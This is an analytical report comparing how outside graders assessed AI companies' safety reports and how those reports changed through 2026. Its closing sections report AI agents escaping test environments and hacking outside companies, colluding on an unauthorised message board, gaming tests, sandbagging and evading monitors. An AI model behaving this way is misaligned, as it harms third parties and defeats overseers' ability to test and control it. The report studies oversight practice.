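| Google kept its old argument after correcting its AI research score | Report | A revised argument |
| Google's multiple-choice tests could no longer rule out danger | Test | Harder questions or laboratory trials |
| The companies did not say what result would change their conclusions | Report, and perhaps the decision process | Thresholds published in advance |

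The last row is the hardest to judge because the published documents don't show whether OpenAI had a clear internal standard for o3's biology results. If it did, it only failed to share that standard. Otherwise, the problem lies in how it made the decision, and a better report would have revealed this without fixing it.

The table omits elicitation because the fault could lie in either place. A low hacking score might mean that Gemini could not solve the challenges or that Google's software hampered it, and only someone who had read records of the attempts could tell which. For its May card, Google had both people and AI check a sample of these records and found no errors that it thought would invalidate the results. An outside tester with access to the same records could confirm this in a short public statement without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

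## Where did the graders agree, and why did they differ?

Few graders judged the same models, which limited how much they could agree on. The table below gives each grader's main verdict, and a blank means the grader did not assess the report on that model. SaferAI and the AI Lab Watch scorecard have no rows because they rated companies.

| Grader | o1 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
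| Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | | Moderate to high detail | Moderate to high detail | No dangerous capability evaluations |
| Reed and colleagues | | Biology tests partly documented | Biology tests documented worst | |
| Stein-Perlman | | Biology conclusion unexplained | No thresholds, no human comparison in biology | |
| Mowshowitz | Many tests used a weaker version | | | |
| Financial Times | | Some testers had only days | | |
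| Fortune | | | No report at launch, despite promises | |
| Nature's reviewers | | | | Needed more detail on safety |

The o1 column is nearly empty because o1's report came out between two editions of the AI Safety Index. R1 has two entries, and only the Index's reviewers compared it directly with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so most of the agreement is about o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Complaints the graders shared

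Readers of the reports can't tell how hard the companies tried to bring out their models' abilities, which is called elicitation. Reed and colleagues found no full account of it in the reports on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman also concluded that outsiders could see little of the companies' elicitation. The complaint is more credible because both hand-picked examples and a systematic checklist led to it.

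SaferAI's high score for OpenAI's account of elicitation does not contradict this, because SaferAI was grading the company's framework, not the report on o3.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited OpenAI with testing models before adding safeguards and advised Google DeepMind to publish results for models without safeguards.

Reed and colleagues also agreed with Stein-Perlman that companies rarely say what evidence would change their conclusions. The Index's reviewers had a related concern, and told even Anthropic, which got the highest grade, to explain in its model cards how each test relates to a particular risk.

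SaferAI's work on frameworks suggests that one cause is how little some companies have done to set a risk tolerance. A company that has not decided how much risk it will accept can hardly say which test result would be too much. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a score sheet based on SaferAI's criteria, gives Google DeepMind 3% for setting a risk tolerance, Anthropic 7% and OpenAI 16%. Setting a tolerance is not enough, though, since xAI scored 57% on the same sheet but published no dangerous capability results for Grok 3.

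Of the reports on the four models, R1's had the least safety information, and no grader disputed this. DeepSeek also came last of seven companies on the scorecard that AI Lab Watch (2025) updated on 13 July. It scored 1% overall and 0% for both risk assessment and sharing information about risks. Other companies also published little about safety. Grok 3, like R1, had no model card, and the Future of Life Institute counted only one page on safety tests in Zhipu's report on GLM-4.

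### How closely did the rankings match?

Three company scorecards were current in July 2025, so their rankings are easy to compare. The ranks below count only the companies in the table.

| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st (2.64) | 1st (35%) | 1st (27%) |
| OpenAI | 2nd (2.10) | 2nd (33%) | 3rd (17%) |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd (1.76) | 4th (20%) | 2nd (21%) |
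| xAI | 4th (1.23) | 5th (18%) | 5th (3%) |
| Meta | 5th (1.06) | 3rd (22%) | 4th (5%) |
| DeepSeek | 6th (0.37) | No score | 6th (1%) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings match. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of companies and *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks.

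Among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the Index and SaferAI agree on the top two but put the other two in opposite orders, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because two unrelated rankings of four companies would match at least this closely one time in six. Four companies can be ranked in only 24 ways, and four of those match SaferAI's order at least this well: the identical order and the three that swap two neighbours.

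xAI is the only other company that both schemes scored. Adding it raises Σd² to 6 and lowers the correlation to 0.7. But five companies have 120 possible orders, of which only 14 match at least this well, so chance would do as well about 12% of the time. The correlation is lower, yet slightly harder to explain by chance.

AI Lab Watch's ranking also has a correlation of 0.7 with SaferAI's for the same five companies. Its correlation with the Index's ranking is higher, at 0.89 for all six companies. Two unrelated rankings would match that well only one time in 60.

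These figures show only how likely the match would be by chance. Graders who read the same documents tend to agree even if those documents are misleading, so a high correlation does not show that the rankings are right.

### Why did Meta and Google DeepMind change places?

SaferAI put Meta above Google DeepMind mainly because Meta had written a better account of what could go wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), another July sheet with SaferAI's criteria, gives Meta 69% for risk modelling, which means working out how a model's abilities could lead to harm. Google DeepMind got 25%. Risk modelling is worth 40% of a dimension that makes up a quarter of the total, so the difference in points is:

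0.40 × 0.25 × (69 − 25) = 4.4

That is more than twice Meta's overall lead of two points. Meta was also ahead on risk analysis, by 36% to 31%. The two companies scored almost the same in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), with 16% for Google DeepMind and 15% for Meta. If these sheets match SaferAI's published totals, Google DeepMind must have narrowed the gap on the remaining dimension, risk treatment.

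A good description of a threat does not show whether a company has tested for it. Meta's framework could deserve a better score than Google DeepMind's even though Meta's safety report was much worse and gave no figures for dangerous capabilities.

The Index's reviewers graded frameworks as well, and Future of Life Institute gave both companies a D+ in that domain. Google DeepMind's lead came from the other five domains. After converting the letters to numbers, it was ahead by:

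- 2.0 points for information sharing
- 1.0 for current harms
- 0.7 for risk assessment
- 0.7 for existential safety
- 0.3 for governance.

Information sharing, which does not cover safety reports, accounted for more than 40% of the lead. The two schemes therefore gave similar results on frameworks, and their overall rankings were reversed mostly because the Index also covers many other topics.

Category weights explain a different reversal, in which AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind above OpenAI although OpenAI did better in the two categories closest to safety reports. OpenAI led by 32% to 29% on risk assessment, which had a weight of 27%, and by 32% to 13% on sharing information about risks, which had a weight of 8%. Google DeepMind came out ahead overall because of its safety research, its planning and its work on preventing scheming. If only the two reporting categories counted, with the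 same relative weights, OpenAI would score 32% and Google DeepMind 25%. OpenAI also had the higher risk assessment grade in the Index.

Timing can explain only part of why the Index ranked xAI above Meta when the other two scorecards did not. The Future of Life Institute finished scoring in early July 2025, before xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. xAI led by 0.17 points, and losing a full letter grade in one domain would have removed nearly all of that lead. But xAI was still ahead by 0.07 points in the Index's December edition. Meta had passed xAI by July 2026, 1.32 to 0.65, though those scores reflect another year of company conduct and don't show that the earlier order was wrong.

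### Did Google compare Gemini with human experts?

The graders disagreed about whether Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results with human performance, which readers can check. In its July 2025 evidence sheet, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Google's biological and chemical tests of the model had "AI (& human) baselines". Reed and colleagues and Stein-Perlman both wrote that Google had made no comparison with humans.

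The graders could all be right if they read different versions of the model card. The Institute cited pages 9 to 11 of the 17-page version, which Google last updated on 9 May. Reed and colleagues used a later document, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025), dated 27 June.

The different versions do not resolve the conflict. On the pages the Institute cited, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. The chart's caption describes it as a list of Gemini models and does not mention people. Human scores appear later in the May card, but for other tests. They are in the chart for RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks, and Google also compared Gemini's stealth with that of people who had attempted the same challenges.

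Reed and colleagues and Stein-Perlman were therefore right about the biology tests. The Institute's entry could be correct only for the first 17-page version, of 28 April, and only if Google included human scores there and deleted them within two weeks, which seems unlikely.

The Institute's staff may have been thinking of the specialists who judged Gemini's answers to open-ended questions, but those specialists marked the test, and a human baseline requires people to take it. Staff may also have copied the phrase from the sheet's entry on AI research, where Google did give human scores.

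Stein-Perlman erred slightly in the other direction when he wrote that Google had offered no "other context" for its biology results. The older Gemini models provide some context, though it is weak.

The mistake probably had little effect on Google's grade. If it led one of the six reviewers to mark Google a step too high for risk assessment, correcting it would lower the domain score from 1.8 to about 1.75, which is still a C-. It matters more to readers of the sheet itself, because it makes Google's biology entry look almost the same as OpenAI's. Both entries list moderate detail, human and AI baselines, and a risk classification. Reed and colleagues found a clear gap between the two reports, partly because of the missing human scores.

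*Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's sheet for its next edition, described Google's tests differently. It named the question sets and added that the model had stayed below Google's alert threshold for these risks. Naming the tests is more useful than making a general statement about baselines, because readers can look up each test and find out how experts scored on it.

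### What counts as detail?

The graders also differed in how much credit they gave for long reports. The Future of Life Institute rated the detail on biological tests "high" for Claude Opus 4, noting that Anthropic had reported more than ten evaluations, and "moderate" for o3, which had four. Reed and colleagues scored each test separately, so extra tests did not raise a report's score. Anthropic's best-documented test met no more of their criteria than OpenAI's best-documented test did.

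Both approaches have merit. More tests cover more of the steps an attacker would have to complete, so a report with ten tests may reveal a danger that a report with four would miss. But ten poorly explained tests can be less useful than one that readers can interpret. SaferAI avoided the problem by scoring only frameworks.

Two graders also differed over Google's account of its hacking tests. The Institute recorded "high" detail, while Stein-Perlman complained about the missing thresholds. Both were right, because Google had described the tests well but left out an important part of the argument.

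The journalists' judgments differed from the scorecards partly because Google later added to its document. The critics in April had only the first, short model card. The Index's reviewers could fairly give credit for the later material, but that material did not make the April criticism wrong.

### How independent were the graders?

Agreement between graders is stronger evidence when they work separately. In July 2025 MLex described the Index and SaferAI's ratings as reports by "two monitoring bodies", and the Future of Life Institute covered both in the same newsletter. A reader could easily have taken SaferAI's results as independent support for the Index.

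The three scorecards were only partly independent, so some agreement between them was to be expected. SaferAI did the analysis for the Index's Safety Frameworks domain, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the reviewers then turned it into grades. The Index also uses AI Lab Watch's tracking of the companies' safety research.

The overlap with SaferAI is too small to explain the similar rankings. Without the Safety Frameworks domain, the five companies would rank in the same order, with Anthropic at about 2.7, OpenAI at 2.1, Google DeepMind at 1.8, xAI at 1.2 and Meta at 1.0.

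Most graders relied on the companies' own documents, which is a more serious overlap. If OpenAI had reported a biology score incorrectly, Stein-Perlman, Reed and colleagues, and the Index's reviewers could all have repeated the error. Their agreement that a report omits something is more reliable, because each of them can confirm the omission by reading the report. Outside tests such as METR's are a better check on the results themselves.

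The field is also small. Jide Alaga helped write both the STREAM checklist and GovAI's rubric for safety frameworks. Seth Donoughe helped write STREAM and helped create the virology test that Reed and colleagues used to criticise OpenAI's choice of format. There are therefore fewer independent judgments than publications. The overlap is no reason to reject the criticism of OpenAI's format, since anyone can compare the two formats.

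According to eWeek, an April 2026 assessment from UC Berkeley compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with high-priority practices for general-purpose AI. The companies followed these practices to varying degrees, and the assessment recommended better documentation and controls, including in risk assessment and in managing models after release. This fits the earlier complaints about missing details, but it concerns the companies' risk management a year after o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, so it cannot confirm a verdict on either model's report. The assessment also may not be entirely independent of the Index, because two members of the Index's July 2025 panel, Stuart Russell and the AI security researcher Jessica Newman, work at Berkeley.

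## Did safety reports improve after the criticism?

OpenAI and Google now publish fuller safety reports than they did for o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they publish them sooner. DeepSeek has improved much less. The Future of Life Institute found no dangerous capability evaluations of V4, which DeepSeek released in spring 2026, just as it had found none for R1. It is hard to show that the graders caused any of the improvement, because new laws, more capable models and break-ins by AI agents came in the same period.

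### Did companies test the version they released?

Critics of the o1 report complained mainly that OpenAI had tested a weaker model than the one it released. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the evidence sheet for the December 2025 Index, recorded whether companies had run their final tests on the version they released. OpenAI did so with GPT-5.5, according to the July 2026 edition. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final tests but described all the changes in its documents. The Institute found no information about DeepSeek's V4.

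The Institute also recorded that the Chinese company Z.ai had tested and released the same version of GLM-5, but this means little because Z.ai gave no details of the tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) addresses several of the older complaints. In it, OpenAI warns that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the figures published at launch. A similar warning would have helped in December 2024, when OpenAI compared an unfinished o1 with a finished o1-preview.

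OpenAI also lists its corrections to the Astra card by date. On 22 September 2026, for example, it replaced the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the original test incorrectly. The same day, it added an appendix on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later, it added another on "dots", a new product that runs on Astra. For o3-pro, by contrast, OpenAI had only referred readers to the o3 report.

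The jailbreak tests are better designed too. In 2024 readers suspected that o1-preview resisted old jailbreaks partly because OpenAI had trained it on them. For Astra, half the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. OpenAI gives confidence intervals for the results and warns that older models score badly partly because the prompts were designed to defeat those models.

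Google ran its hacking tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer. The model did significantly worse with Deep Think. OpenAI's critics had assumed that o3-pro would be more dangerous than o3 because it thinks longer. Google's result shows that longer reasoning can also make a model worse at hacking tests, so a company needs to test both settings.

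In 2025, Kevin Bankston feared that Google would publish one full report per model family and leave later versions untested. Google did retest Gemini 3.1 Pro in each of its main risk areas. But Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the model's limitations and how Google evaluated it. Further details are in a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro, so anyone assessing the newer model needs three documents.

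### How long did readers wait?

| Model | First access | Safety results | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | 2 February 2025, top subscribers | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, general public | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, vetted cyber defenders | 13 October 2026 | 13 days |
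| R1 | January 2025, anyone | September 2025, in Nature | 8 months |
| V4 | Spring 2026 | No dangerous capability results found by 3 June 2026 | Unknown |

OpenAI published details of Astra's tests on release day, as it had promised. It also published a short summary, *Safety overview* (2026), for people who would not read the full card.

Google's record is harder to judge. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety on 13 October. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page also dates Argon's card 13 October, but it lists only the latest update, so Google may have posted an earlier version.

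The delay matters less than it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google limited access this time. In March 2025, it had called that model "experimental" while offering it to everyone. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reported that the new model went first to trusted cyber defenders, with paying customers to follow. If those customers got access on or after 13 October, they could read about the risks before using the model.

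Google also avoided a long delay with Gemini 3 Pro, whose card has the same date as its launch, 18 November 2025.

### Why DeepSeek V4 still has an F

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 sheet lists "Not Mentioned" for V4 under weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, scheming and manipulation, and also under elicitation and trials with human volunteers. This wording is more accurate than the "None" that the Institute used for R1.

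DeepSeek published safety results when it revised the R1 paper for Nature, and it could have run the same refusal and jailbreak tests on V4 with little extra work. The Institute's sheet focuses on dangerous capabilities, so it does not show whether DeepSeek published ordinary safety tests of V4 elsewhere.

The Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers the most severe AI risks or specifies how to assess them. A draft standard in Shanghai mentions biological weapons, deception and self-replication, but its detailed testing requirement covers only help with cyberattacks.

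Other companies that had published little in 2025 have since published more. xAI published no results from dangerous capability tests for Grok 3, but it reported biology, hacking and deception tests for Grok 4.1. Meta's report on Muse Spark has more than 50 pages on severe risks, and Meta acknowledged that without safeguards the model reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

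### What result would have changed the conclusion?

Stein-Perlman had wanted companies to explain which test results would have changed their minds. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology, unlike o3, so the remaining question was whether the newer model had reached Critical, the next level.

OpenAI's answer was more precise than before. According to the Future of Life Institute, GPT-5.5 stayed below numerical limits OpenAI had set in advance for the laboratory and biological design tests most relevant to its Critical threshold, but exceeded the comparison scores on some knowledge tests. OpenAI also described its human baselines in more detail. For one test with three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols, it recruited 12 people with doctorates. The expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%.

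OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 below Critical in cybersecurity because the model could not independently produce complete, working attacks on well-defended real systems. It classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical because that model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A reader of the GPT-5.5 report could have predicted that such a result would change the classification.

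OpenAI's older tests could not have settled the question, because GPT-5.5 did so well on the professional hacking exercises that they were no longer informative.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which examines eight release documents including those for o1 and Gemini 3 Pro, proposes a useful standard. An outsider should be able to trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. OpenAI's cyber argument meets the first part. Its argument about AI research is weaker. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 had no plausible chance of reaching the High threshold because it had improved only modestly on GPT-5.4, but a small improvement does not show how far either model was from that threshold.

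Google has changed its argument less. It concluded, much as it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro, that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave accurate and usable information about weapons but not sufficiently complete instructions for the critical stages. Its comparisons are better, though, because it now compares some of the model's help with what people can find on the web. It also cites preliminary results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices who used language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. Ho and Berg wanted this kind of evidence, but it comes from a model older than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

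Google DeepMind acknowledged in its report on Gemini 3 Pro that estimates of harm in its threat scenarios are "highly uncertain" because there is so little data. That is a good reason not to give a precise probability of catastrophe, but Google could still publish the test score at which it would add safeguards.

Google had reached a more cautious conclusion by the time it released Argon. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had reviewed the o1 report, wrote in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's summary "cannot rule out various thresholds". That conclusion is easier to defend than a claim that a model is below a threshold, but it makes the case for release depend more on the safeguards.

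Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives about ten pages to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, compared with about three for the corresponding tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It has separate sections on threat scenarios, outside testing, and whether the model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms on them.

Mowshowitz praised Google for publishing 217 pages alongside a 14-page model card, but he found the long report frustrating because it often gave scores without enough explanation for him to tell what they meant. He also accused Google of switching between two older Gemini models for comparison, depending on the measure, so that Argon always came out ahead. His clearest example was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In the model card, Google said that its red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", but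 readers can't learn much from that without knowing the thresholds.

Google named four outside testers in August 2025, after months of questions about Gemini 2.5 Pro. But in his review of the Gemini 3 Pro documents, Mowshowitz complained that Google had again not named the testing organisations. He pointed out that named testers could at least confirm Google's basic account when the model came out.

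Some subjects have received less attention over time. OpenAI tested o1 for persuasion, but the Institute found no manipulation tests for GPT-5.5. OpenAI last mentioned a randomised trial of how much a model helps people cause harm in its GPT-5 system card. Google did test Gemini 3.1 Pro for manipulation, using human participants. In the strongest result, the odds that people changed their beliefs were 3.6 times as high as with a non-AI comparison. This was the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below Google's alert threshold.

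### What did the July 2026 reviewers still want?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each received a C+ for risk assessment in July 2026. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, this was a better grade than a year earlier. OpenAI led narrowly because it tested for a broader range of risks and used a wider variety of outside testers. Google was slightly behind because its model cards were less detailed.

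The reviewers found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model they graded. They also objected that OpenAI and Google paid some of their outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. One reviewer criticised the whole field for using an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and not explaining how companies choose which risks to test.

They were also worried about what happens before release. OpenAI disclosed that its model had been widely used inside the company before outside testing finished. The Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before it begins, stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and tell the authorities when a model crosses a threshold. It asked both OpenAI and Google to make their thresholds measurable. It also advised Google to make clear who can halt a release, appoint an executive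 risk officer and commission an independent audit. It advised DeepSeek to start by publishing a safety framework.

A better safety report could disclose who made a decision and what evidence they had, but it could not by itself make an advisory group independent or give an auditor access.

### What does the law require companies to publish?

The voluntary promises that critics cited in 2025 had no deadlines. American state laws now set deadlines for large developers, while the EU relies more on reports to its regulator.

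| Rules | In force | What a developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, under the AI Act | The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later | A full report to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Public summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the company's framework |
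| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Largely the same public summaries as in California |

In California and New York, developers must publish these summaries by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The Future of Life Institute lists the same duty in Illinois's SB 315, which also requires independent audits.

California's most extensive reporting duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. A company can comply by publishing a summary, so readers still might not learn how many questions a biology test had or what score would have changed a conclusion.

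OpenAI and Google both signed the EU Code, which commits them to using up-to-date elicitation methods and making their evaluations valid and reproducible. But they send the full report to the AI Office, so outside graders may never see the evidence that would resolve their complaints.

Limited releases can also make it unclear when the deadline applies. California does not count access as deployment if it is given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Google called Argon's first users "early testers" and said their feedback would help it adjust the safeguards, but they were also using the model to defend real systems. If defence was the main purpose, the deadline applied on 30 September. Otherwise, it applied only at the wider release.

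In February 2026 a watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, without the protections against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own framework required. Fortune reported that OpenAI denied any violation. The company argued that the protections were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, which its tests had not shown. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

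The dispute shows why clear conditions matter more once a framework has legal force. If OpenAI had stated clearly which combination of capabilities triggered the protections, outsiders could have checked its report against the rule. Companies may respond to the law by writing more precise frameworks, by promising less in them, or both.

### Did grading cause the improvement?

More companies now answer the graders' questions, which is the clearest change the graders can claim. Five of the nine companies completed the Index's latest survey, including four that had not completed the first. When five companies took part in the previous edition, Cumming called their participation "a win for transparency".

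Tegmark, the Institute's president, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He has an interest in saying so, and Axios reported no specific change that resulted. Answering the survey also counts towards the grade, so companies may have taken part more to improve their grades than because their safety work had changed. xAI, which had answered earlier surveys, did not answer this one.

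There is less evidence that the STREAM checklist changed anything. The Institute's summaries of the GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tests include items from the checklist, such as question counts and expert baselines, but do not mention it. OpenAI had reported some of these items for o3 before McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM.

In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind said it was including more essential information than in earlier cards, and hoped this would help developers build more responsible products. It did not credit its critics there, though a company might be reluctant to do so.

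Starting with o3 in April 2025, OpenAI ran its final automated tests on launch candidates. This was four months after Mowshowitz criticised the o1 report. Neither the EU duties nor California's law applied yet, so OpenAI probably didn't make the change to comply with them. Mowshowitz's criticism may have helped, but OpenAI's staff already knew about the problem and could have fixed it without his criticism.

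Google's improvement is harder to explain because any of three earlier events could have influenced it. Google published the Gemini 3 Pro card on launch day in November 2025. In August, British parliamentarians had demanded prompt reports and the EU duties had begun, and in September California had passed its law.

In July 2026, the reviewers told OpenAI to assess risks before broad internal use. By September, OpenAI had introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it, followed by a period of restricted access. The timing is consistent with the Index having influenced OpenAI, but in the OpenAI card, the company attributes its new controls to a break-in by its agents that month and to Astra's cyber capabilities, which required safeguards under its framework.

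DeepSeek's record suggests that a bad grade has little effect by itself. The Institute gave the company low grades in two editions of its scorecard and still found no dangerous capability evaluations for V4, whereas Nature's reviewers had got the company to provide some safety tests. The comparison is imperfect, because DeepSeek also faced less legal pressure and its models had fallen behind the leading ones. Scorecards may still help by giving legislators, customers and journalists a list of faults to act on, but that influence would be indirect and hard to measure.

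### Did the reports warn of the 2026 break-ins?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

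OpenAI and METR had described smaller versions of this behaviour, such as o1-preview getting around a broken hacking exercise and o3 tampering with a timer. Readers therefore knew that models might attack a test instead of completing it, but they had much less warning that hundreds of agents might cooperate or that the victim might be an outside company.

In its GPT-5.5 report, OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had the tendencies or long-range autonomy needed to copy itself out of the company or sabotage internal research. The Hugging Face attack shows that a list of internal risks can be too short, though it does not disprove OpenAI's statement, which concerned one model and different kinds of harm. The Index had a similar gap, since its indicator on dangerous capability evaluations focuses on models released to the public. The reviewers had warned about internal use, but a test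 can cause damage before employees start using a model.

Google had a similar problem. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* cited a September Wall Street Journal report that Gemini models had escaped their test environment and hacked three companies. Google's published tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro had covered stealth and situational awareness, which a model might use to deceive its overseers, but a model may not need to deceive anyone to attack the wrong target during a hacking exercise. The hacking scores gave some indication of what Gemini could do, but not of whether Google's test environment would contain it.

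The newer reports cover this risk more fully. Google's Argon report has a section on AI control, including monitoring and prevention. OpenAI describes isolating Astra more strictly and using monitors that alert people who can stop its work. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added an explanation of which alignment tests it had created after training and how one of them related to the Hugging Face incident. This matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training and still behave badly in a new situation. OpenAI also noted that finding no failures does not show that the model is reliable everywhere.

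OpenAI also disclosed a problem that may make future reports harder to interpret. When given adversarial instructions to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Because these results depended on those instructions, they are not evidence that Astra hid its abilities in the ordinary tests. Mowshowitz reported a related problem with Argon, which recognised tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did. He found mixed evidence on how much this had affected its scores.
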